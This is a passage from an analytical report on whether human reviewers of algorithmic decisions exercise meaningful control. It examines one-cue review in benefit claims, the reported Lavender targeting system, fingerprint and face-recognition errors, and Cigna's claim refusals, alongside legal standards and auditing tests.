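Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared once the analysis took other factors into account. In a claims office, a form that requires a written justification for overruling a flag but only a click for accepting it will push reviewers towards accepting.

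Participants' attitudes mattered more than any of these procedures. People who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI and automation caught more of the errors and were more accurate than people who liked them. Fewer than half the participants had answered those questions, though, and the test favoured sceptics because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have given 57% accuracy, and accepting every one 43%. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions. With a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, the same scepticism could easily make a reviewer less accurate.

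The kinds of error people caught are the best evidence in this experiment of what they checked. They corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. They corrected only 31% of figures that were in the table but broke one of the rules for what counted, such as by covering the whole company, although the rules were on every screen. Many people may have checked only whether the number matched the table, which is close to relying on a single cue. But the tables with these rule-breaking figures were also hard, so some people probably tried to apply the rules and failed.

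People spent an average of 55 seconds on the suggestions they judged correctly and 55 on those they got wrong, so time spent doesn't help tell the two groups apart.

### Deciding separately

The hybrid confirmation tree takes the decision about whether to trust the machine away from the reviewer. It works in three steps:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the machine's verdict, and the machine judges it separately.
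2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the verdict either, breaks the tie.

In effect, the two people and the machine take a majority vote, but the office needs the second person only when the first two votes differ. If p_H is each person's accuracy, p_AI the machine's, and their errors are unrelated, the tree is right with probability

p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)·p_H + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·p_H

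If people are right 75% of the time and the machine is right 80% of the time, this gives an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.11 + 0.15 = 0.86, which is better than either alone. But when the machine is wrong, both people have to be right to overrule it, which happens only 56% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* tested the tree on its ten data sets by pairing up people who had judged the same case without help. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every data set, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation and worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could identify only 51% of the time. The least accurate third of people gained the most from the tree, about eight points more than from advice, while the most accurate third gained two.

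The tree required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set, which is a substantial amount of extra work. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. When the first person rightly disagreed with the AI, the second agreed with the first only 47% of the time. If people's errors were unrelated to each other and to the AI's errors, that figure would be close to people's ordinary accuracy. Cases that the AI gets wrong evidently tend to mislead people too, so the second person's judgement is a weaker cue in the cases where it matters most.

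On average, the tree was right only about as often as someone who always followed the AI. The AI and the first person disagreed on about a third of all cases. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 of these disagreements and wrong in about 13. The second person wrongly rejected the AI's answer in 29% of the 21 and rightly rejected it in 47% of the 13, which is about six cases each. The tree did better than the AI on data sets where people were good at the task and worse where they were poor at it.

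For benefit claims, a procedure's effect on people the classifier wrongly flags matters more than its average effect. Suppose an office applies the tree to the 50 flagged requests in the first table of this report, six of them fraudulent and 44 honest, and that each employee judges 75% of either kind correctly without seeing the flag. An employee deciding alone would refuse about 11 honest applicants and catch four or five of the six frauds. Under the tree, an honest applicant needs both employees to believe him, because the flag already counts as a vote against him. The office would refuse about 19 honest applicants and catch between five and six frauds, which is about eight more honest people refused for roughly one more fraud caught.

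The tree is a poor choice here because most of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier gets 92% of all requests right. The tree would have less effect, good or bad, if both employees decided on the payslip alone, because the second would mostly repeat the first one's judgement.

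## Reports from systems in use

DWP's published ratios show that its staff often disagree with the classifier, but not what they look at when they do. For a few other systems, some information about what reviewers checked comes from officers who talked to a journalist, arrests of the wrong person, and an experiment that researchers ran during ordinary casework. Most of these accounts became public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often reviewers rely on a single cue.

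### Twenty seconds and one question

The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. It concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Abraham spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The military disputes most of what they told him.

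*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist who have studied Lavender, describes how the scoring is thought to work. The program starts with data on a small number of confirmed militants. It compares everyone else in Gaza with them, using information such as phone records, movements, payments and family ties, and scores the resemblance from 1 to 100. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a target. Because the starting data include no confirmed civilians, the developers can't use them to count false flags, so somebody has to check a sample of flags by hand.

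According to the longer text of Abraham's article that the AI Incident Database reprints, army intelligence staff checked several hundred people flagged by Lavender and found that the program had classified 90% of them correctly. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind each name.

From then on, the officers said, they checked only whether a suspected junior militant was a man. The army assumed that the system had made a mistake if it flagged a woman, because neither group has women in its military wing. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

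The program had already flagged every name that reached B., so only the person's sex could change his answer. By his account, officers made other checks at first, and this one-cue rule became the protocol once the program seemed to be right most of the time. In the lie-detection studies, Verschuere and colleagues also assigned people one cue, but they had measured how well it separated lies from truthful statements.

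Lack of time doesn't fully explain the rule either. If "dozens" means 60, B. spent 20 minutes a day on these checks, and checks ten times as long would have taken a little over three hours a day. He may have had plenty of other work, and he described superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer gave a different reason, saying a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower.

### What a check of sex can remove

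According to B., the program marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10% of the flags were wrong, as in the army's sample, 3,700 of these people were not militants. No published figure shows how many of them were women, so the table includes several possible shares.

| Share of the wrong flags that are women | Women removed | Wrongly flagged men approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
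| None | 0 | 3,700 | 10.0% |
| One in ten | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| Half | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| All | 3,700 | 0 | 0% |

The check removes every wrongly flagged woman but no wrongly flagged man, so it would be enough only if the program never flagged the wrong man. The officers gave examples of such mistakes, including police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. B. said that most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. If he had given it to his wife, her voice would have exposed the error.

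Learning that a flagged person is a man raises the chance that he is a militant, but only from 90% to 90.9% in the second row. The increase is the same for every man on the list, so sex is a redundant cue among flagged men, like the new bank account that every flagged applicant had.

The number of wrong flags may well have been higher than 3,700. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and the list then filled up with police and civil defence workers. A lower threshold normally means a larger share of flags is wrong, so a 90% result from an earlier sample would not apply at the lower threshold. The result also depends on what counts as a militant. A source who had worked with the data science team said Lavender's training data included civil defence workers.

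The sample is also the closest thing to evidence of what a fuller review would have decided. Staff who checked the flagged people in it by hand disagreed with the program on about one in ten. If the later flags were no better than those in the sample, and officers had examined them as thoroughly, they would have rejected about 3,700 of the 37,000, including the men.

B. argued for relying on the program because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable worry about officers who choose targets from scratch. It is a weaker reason not to read the evidence on people already flagged, because at that stage an officer could only take names off the list. At worst, a vengeful reviewer could approve everyone, and an officer who checked only that each target was a man already came close to doing that.

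### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It said the "system" the newspaper asked about is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial and the accusation are partly about different things, since the IDF described what analysts must do and the officers described what happened in practice. Elliott (2024) reconciles them this way in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggesting that the army built the tools to support analysts and that officers began to treat the output as validation in the rush after 7 October. He also points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. But part of the denial is harder to reconcile with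 footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of a military data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The officer said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions.

Elliott's other evidence of haste is less relevant to Lavender. He calculates from the air force's announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and doubts that lawyers could have reviewed them properly at that rate. But the officers said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists more than a week after those strikes. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply below Elliott's article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that scholars should treat reports based on unnamed sources with extreme caution.

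It matters a great deal whether anyone later rechecked the evidence that the person was a militant. Mimran and Dahan, two Israeli academics cited by Elliott, describe a "target room" where senior intelligence officers and legal advisers analyse the recommendations more carefully and, Mimran says, sometimes reject them. If they re-examined that evidence, B.'s check was only the first of several. B. mentioned one later step, an examination of the expected harm to civilians, but that concerns who else is in the house and could not reveal that the man himself was the wrong target.

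The argument resumed in 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. The IDF said in a rebuttal, reported in JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, that intelligence witnesses usually know only the early stages of a process in which commanders make the final decision. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its interviewees included people involved in final authorisation. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece, quotes that reply but argues that the important question is whether those people gave the testimony about final decisions.

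Only some of the film's 24 anonymous interviewees talk about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, so the film has fewer than 24 witnesses to the single check. Much of the material had already appeared in +972 Magazine and elsewhere, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

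Abraham's sources also differ about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, before or around the time when others said the army approved the lists. Another said that a few weeks later the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. They may have worked in different units. These accounts aren't enough to work out how many people the army attacked after checking only their sex. The 37,000 is the number of people marked, some of whom were never attacked.

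It is also unclear what officers did after hearing a woman's voice. They might have dropped the target or started looking for the man who used to own the phone. In the second case, a "removed" flag would sometimes have been transferred to a different person.

### How later writers have used the account

Legal scholars have mostly discussed the check as the officers described it. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), published nine days after Abraham's article, called the check superficial. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), Wolf uses Lavender as an illustration but notes that the facts are in dispute and does not claim that the army used the system as reported.

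Wolf separates several steps at which an attacker can mistake a civilian for a target, and two of them help to show how useful the check of sex was. Classification is deciding whether a person belongs to the armed group. Identification is establishing that the individual about to be attacked is the person who was classified. If a militant's phone has passed to his brother, identification can fail even if the classification was correct. Checking the sex of the voice tests identity only by excluding half the population, and it barely tests membership.

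He argues that an army can also reduce errors in ways that don't depend on the operator, by changing how the system classifies people or which features it uses. However, stricter standards miss more real militants, and the same number of officers process fewer targets when they have more time for each one.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, want armies to test the model together with its screens, its operators and the pace of work, because a model that does well in a laboratory may do badly when people have only seconds to judge its output. They cite a report that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. That figure comes from one officer's estimate of how long he normally spent, and he did not say that anyone had limited him to 20 seconds. The claim that the only check was the target's sex has somewhat better support, since Abraham attributes it to "sources"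 in the plural.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972 Magazine, that the main problem is scale. When officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, he argues, a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is being killed. The table supports his argument to the extent that an approved list can look almost exactly like the one the program produced.

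### Fingerprints and the top of the list

Police search systems give fingerprint examiners a list of candidates, ranked by how closely each resembles the print from the crime scene, and the examiners compare the candidates with that print. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that examiners rely too much on the ranking, so they declare more false matches at the top of the list and miss more true ones further down.

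In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and three other researchers tested whether a print's position in a list of candidates affects fingerprint examiners' decisions. They slipped 3,680 lists of 15 candidates into the normal casework of 23 examiners, 160 each, and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners missed it or called it inconclusive. False matches were more common near the top, and some occurred even though the right print was further down the same list.

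This is better evidence than an officer's recollection, because the examiners were professionals doing what they believed was real work and the researchers knew the right answers. But it doesn't show that rank was the only cue, because examiners who went by rank alone would have named the first candidate on every list, and these examiners did not.

Some reliance on rank is also sensible. If the program usually puts the true match first, an examiner should require less evidence for the first candidate than for the tenth, just as Meyer and Kuchar's ideal reviewer lowers her criterion after a flag. The experiment made the ranking less informative than usual, and the examiners could not have known this, so their errors may partly reflect a habit that works well on ordinary lists. That habit would not excuse a false match when a better candidate was a few places down, since the examiner could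 have found it by comparing the other candidates.

### Face matches that outweighed height and weight

Face-recognition software also returns a list of similar faces, usually from a database of police photographs. Police departments commonly describe a match as a lead that a detective must confirm with other evidence, but in some cases the other evidence clearly contradicted the match.

In August 2025, The New York Times reported on an arrest that followed a face-recognition search. A woman in Manhattan had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighing about 160 pounds. The police arrested Trevis Williams, who was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time of the incident. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

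The detectives also had the woman's choice of Williams from a set of photographs, but that evidence was not fully independent of the software's match. If a database holds a million faces and one in 10,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness, a suspect chosen at random would fool her once in 10,000 times. The software searches for the 100 faces that would fool her and puts them at the top of its list, so her choice mostly confirms that the software found a good likeness. Height, weight and location were the useful cues, because the software had not used them to select Williams.

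In a similar case in 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over stolen watches. Kashmir Hill described the case in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. The person who picked Williams from a photo line-up had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's video. Police had not checked whether Williams had an alibi, though he had posted a video at about the time of the theft. Under a 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest people based only on a face match, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. That rule fits the problem well because it requires evidence beyond facial resemblance.

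In 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and a photo identification. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. As in the Trevis Williams case, anyone could have seen the mismatch by the time they met the suspect.

The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. We can't calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many searches were run and how many arrests followed. We also learn little from these cases about detectives who use matches well. If a detective discards a match because the man is eight inches too tall, she makes no arrest, so no newspaper reports it, and there may be no record of why she rejected him.

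### A signature every 1.2 seconds

For Cigna, an American health insurer, we know more about how long reviewers spent than about the cue they used, whereas for Lavender we have an account of the cue and only an estimate of the time. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a program called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not accept. A company doctor then signs the refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

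At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. A person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have opened most of the patients' files. The average doesn't show which cue they used, though. A doctor might have signed because the program had flagged the claim, or glanced at the diagnosis and agreed, or signed a whole batch without looking at the claims. A former Cigna doctor described signing in batches this way, with 50 claims submitted in about ten seconds.

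The doctors could also have averaged 1.2 seconds per claim while treating claims very differently, for example by spending 0.2 seconds on 99 of every 100 claims and 100 seconds on the other one. They would then have reviewed about 3,000 claims with some care, and it would matter a great deal how they chose those claims. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the program was meant to speed up payment of routine claims.

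The success rate of appeals would be a poor guide to how often a fuller review would reverse a refusal. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a refusal of this kind, and those who do are likely to have larger bills or stronger cases than the rest. An insurer could find out by giving a few hundred randomly chosen refusals to doctors who have time to read the files and don't know what the program decided.

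## Whether one-cue review meets the standard of meaningful human control

People who ask for meaningful human control want to rule out decisions like those of a Cigna doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds, even though on paper the doctor has decided 50 claims. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into debates about autonomous weapons in 2013, and philosophers, courts and regulators have since developed several such standards. The doctor would fail nearly all of them. The results would be more mixed for an employee who opens every file, looks for a payslip and decides on that alone.

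### Reasons and responsible people

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helped design or use the system be able to understand what it can do and that others may justifiably blame her for its effects.

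"System" here includes the people as well as the machine. We can test the tracking condition by asking whether the outcome would change if a relevant fact did. The man of 58 has a letter from his bank explaining why his account is new. If the office would refuse him with or without the letter, its decision doesn't track that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process behind it would respond to good reasons for acting otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza don't require it to respond to every good reason, so it is unclear how many reasons a reviewer may miss and still be in control.

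Someone other than the reviewer can meet the tracing condition. DWP doesn't tell its employees that a model selected a request, so they can't easily understand the model's effects, and a manager or developer has to understand them instead.

### Decisions that the law treats as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such decisions with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract requires it or a law allows it, but it must then provide safeguards, which usually include the chance to have a human look at the case.

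In guidelines on the article, the EU's data protection authorities explain that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the program's output without any real influence on the result. For the review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU read the article broadly in December 2023. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

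So an organisation can't avoid the article by having one company run the classifier and another sign the decision. But a high refusal rate is weak evidence that staff drew strongly on a score, because staff who read the files might have refused the same people.

DWP is subject to Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. How far the decision rests on profiling is one factor in judging whether involvement is meaningful, but the Act sets no minimum number of documents that a person must read.

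### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems, such as programs that assess eligibility for public benefits or select job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

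Article 14 is mostly about what reviewers can do, so an employee who could reverse a verdict but never does is not enough to breach it. The rule is stricter for face recognition and similar ways of identifying people at a distance, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement. Two officers who both compare only the faces would seem to satisfy the wording, even if the suspect is eight inches too tall to be the perpetrator.

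The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. It also takes four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the decisions are automated. The EDPS notes that this is advice, not a legal interpretation.

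Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that both Article 22 and Article 14 take too simple a view of human involvement. They classify arrangements by the questions the machine sends to the person. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process continue or stop it. In "endpoint action", the person answers one question at the end, and that answer is the result. In "involved interaction", the person answers several questions along the way, and each answer affects what the machine does next. They expect involved interaction to have the most potential for safety.

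A claims officer who can approve or decline a request has endpoint action. But this classification covers only an officer's powers, and an officer who declines every flagged request has the same powers as one who reads the files. The classification would help an office design a review, but not find out how its staff carry it out.

### Verifying a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. If there is doubt, Article 50 requires them to treat the person as a civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to verify binding on all states under customary international law.

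The duty doesn't require a set number of cues. A soldier who sees someone shooting at him doesn't need a second one. Whether one cue is enough depends on whether a further check was practicable and could have revealed a mistake. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, listening only for a male voice would not meet the duty wherever they had time to look at the evidence, because that check could never reveal that a man was the wrong target.

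No treaty yet defines human control over weapons. United Nations talks on the subject take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block an agreement. A group of government experts worked on a text for three years. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This included having a human assess the legal obligations and taking measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

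By the time the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide what form the control takes, according to the transcript of a later meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

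The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The ICRC (2026) had asked for negotiations in 2027 and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

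A binding text along these lines might not cover an officer who checks a list of names. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. If an officer approves each name before an attack, the list is probably advice to the officer and not such a weapon. The duty to verify applies in both cases.

### Three reviewers compared

The table applies four of these standards to the three forms of one-cue review. It omits the tracing condition and Article 14 because they depend mainly on how an office sets up the review rather than on which cue its staff use.

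| Standard | Follows the verdict | Checks one feature | Follows the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to relevant reasons | No | To one reason | Only to reasons on the screen |
| Counts as a human decision under GDPR Article 22 | No | Probably, but she ignores other relevant data | Doubtful if the classifier picks the highlights |
| Improves the decisions (EDPS) | No | If the classifier hasn't already used the feature | Rarely |
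| Does everything feasible to verify a target | Only if no check was feasible | Only if no further check was feasible | Only if no further check was feasible |

The verdict follower fails the standard, however accurate she is, because nothing in the file could have changed her decision. In the imaginary factory with the good machine, obeying the light was almost the best possible policy, and a manager might reasonably adopt it. But the manager would then have automated the decision and should describe it as automated, so that people get the legal safeguards for such decisions.

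Whether the payslip reviewer's check helps depends on the classifier. As with the new bank accounts earlier, it may help a great deal in an office whose classifier lacks that information and change nothing in one where every flagged file shows the same feature. By the EDPS's definition, her oversight is meaningful only in the first office, although she does the same work in both. The tracking condition gives the same result in both offices, because in either one she would decide differently if a file without a new bank account ever reached her.

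A designer could make the screen highlight the best evidence against the flag instead of the classifier's reasons for it. A reviewer who followed the highlights would then clear some people the classifier had wrongly flagged. But she would still respond only to reasons the designer had thought of, and the designer would have more control over the outcome than she would.

### What can be said for a single good cue

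Ignoring most of the file is not enough reason to reject the payslip reviewer, because using more evidence can make people's judgments worse. Lie-detection judges did worse when they rated three weaker cues as well as detail. No classifier was involved there, but a reviewer who adds the verdict, the score and a highlighted feature to her payslip check is mixing a cue of her own with three from one program. She could easily do worse than with the payslip alone.

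A one-cue rule is also easy to state. An office can publish it so that applicants know what to send, and a court can read it. The office can calculate how often the rule goes wrong for older people or couples. The EDPS recommends that designers consider simple models, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions because people can see how they work. The same argument applies to reviewers, since someone who weighs 40 pages in her head may be unable to explain how she did it, or may explain it wrongly.

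If the rule is so simple, though, a program could apply it, and the office would hardly need a reviewer. The best reply is that some cues need a person. A program can more easily record whether a file contains a payslip than judge whether the payslip looks genuine or whether a statement is detailed. A reviewer who makes that kind of judgement contributes something, even if she contributes nothing else.

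### People whom the rule can never help

A more serious objection is that reasons outside the cue can never change the outcome. A self-employed cleaner with no payslip might send bank statements, invoices and a letter from a client, but a reviewer who looks only for payslips would always refuse her.

This matters even when the one-cue rule makes fewer mistakes, as an invented example shows. Of the 50 flagged requests in the report's first table, 44 are honest and six are fraudulent. Suppose 30 of the honest applicants and one of the fraudsters have a payslip. One employee approves everyone with a payslip. Her colleague reads everything but combines the information badly, and correctly judges only 60% of the honest applicants and 60% of the fraudsters. Anyone either employee refuses applies again, and a different employee using the same method decides.

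| | Payslip rule | Reads everything, right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people refused the first time | 14 | 18 |
| Honest people refused both times | 14 | 7 |
| Fraudsters approved the first time | 1 | 2 |
| Fraudsters approved by the second time | 1 | 4 |

On the first round, the payslip rule is better in every respect. After the second, the 14 honest people without payslips are still waiting, while the careless reader has approved all but seven of the honest applicants. (In practice employees tend to make the same mistakes, so more than seven would probably be refused twice.) The careless reader also lets more fraudsters through on a second try, so an office that mainly wants to stop fraud could reasonably prefer the payslip rule. But that rule gives the 14 people no way to persuade anyone, whereas the people the careless reader refused had a real chance each time.

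In 1970 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a similar rule, under which a department refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges accepted the rule, provided the department stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

Given that proviso, the benefits office could keep the payslip rule for ordinary cases but have a person read the rest of the file when an applicant without a payslip sends other evidence. The rule would still settle most requests quickly, and the cleaner's invoices could change the result. The office would have to check that staff read the invoices.

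### Checking the institution instead of each case

Some critics oppose relying on the individual reviewer at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The policies then make faulty programs look acceptable, because officials can point to a person who was supposed to catch the mistakes. Green proposes that an agency first justify using a program, with evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public would then have a say, through a democratic process, before the agency could adopt it.

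Several cases in the EDPS's paper support the worry about individuals. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, sent people debt notices based on mismatched income data. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many let them through under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers in public employment offices could change the category that a program gave to a jobseeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. More training in reading files would not have solved this problem, because the advisers lacked permission to act on what they read. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow a program designed to be fair than one that wasn't.

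Johann Laux (2023), whose ideas the EDPS summarises, wants institutions built on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes fail. His suggestions include limited terms for overseers, decisions by several people, and the right to challenge results in court.

These proposals would probably prevent more harm than asking reviewers to concentrate harder. But approving a system in advance does little for the cleaner it refuses next week. The EDPS raises a related concern that when only a sample of decisions is checked, the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample may never learn that something went wrong. Green's proposal would still let an agency use individual review if there is evidence that it works.

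### Tests for an auditor

An auditor could gather that evidence. She should start with the office's rules and targets, because she will learn little from testing the staff if managers punish them for overruling the classifier. She should then check how often the staff agree with it, though this is only a starting point. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. To learn how much of that agreement was deference, the auditor can have officers record their own judgement on a sample of cases before they see the program's, as the EDPS also suggests.

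The accuracy of overrulings shows whether the review is helping, but it needs careful interpretation when most flags are false. The table below has 500 flagged requests, 440 honest and 60 fraudulent, in the same proportions as before.

| Employee | Overrules | Share of overrulings that are right | Share of accepted flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 0 | | 12% |
| Overrules at random | 345 | 88% | 12% |
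| Judges 75% of either kind correctly | 345 | 96% | 29% |
| Checks only for a payslip | 310 | 97% | 26% |

An employee who overrules flags without looking at the files is right 88% of the time, which a manager might mistake for good performance. The auditor should therefore compare each accuracy figure with the result of guessing. She also needs to know whether requests were refused correctly, so the office has to properly investigate a random sample of refusals, using people who don't know what the classifier or the employee decided.

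The payslip reviewer does about as well on this test as the employee who reads the whole file. To tell them apart, the auditor needs files where the payslip cue conflicts with the rest of the evidence. She could prepare 20 test requests with no payslip but strong evidence of honesty, and another 20 with a payslip and strong evidence of fraud. Someone who relies only on payslips will refuse the first set and approve the second. If careful employees approve at least 30% of requests like those in the first set, the chance that a careful employee refuses all 20 is less than one in 1,000.

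A reviewer might approve a few of these requests by accident, so the auditor should add some that have neither a payslip nor any other good evidence. If the reviewer approves those as often as the first set, she is probably just making mistakes. The auditor won't know in advance which cue a reviewer uses, so she should build similar sets for the verdict, the highlighted features and any other likely cue. Airport security software already does something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to luggage X-rays, then showing screeners whether they spotted them.

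The auditor should also find out whether reviewers can use information that the classifier lacked. She can compare the classifier's inputs with what is on the reviewer's screen. If the two are the same, even a diligent reviewer can only weigh the same facts differently. If the reviewer has more, the auditor can prepare pairs of files that differ only in something the classifier doesn't see, such as a letter from the bank. The classifier gives both the same score and verdict, so any difference in the reviewers' decisions comes from the letter. If the decisions don't differ, a log of which documents reviewers opened would help explain why.

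If strong evidence of this kind never changes a decision, the office can give its reviewers more time and better access to the file. Or it can accept that the classifier is making the decisions and provide what the law requires for automated decisions, including a person who will listen to the cleaner when she objects.
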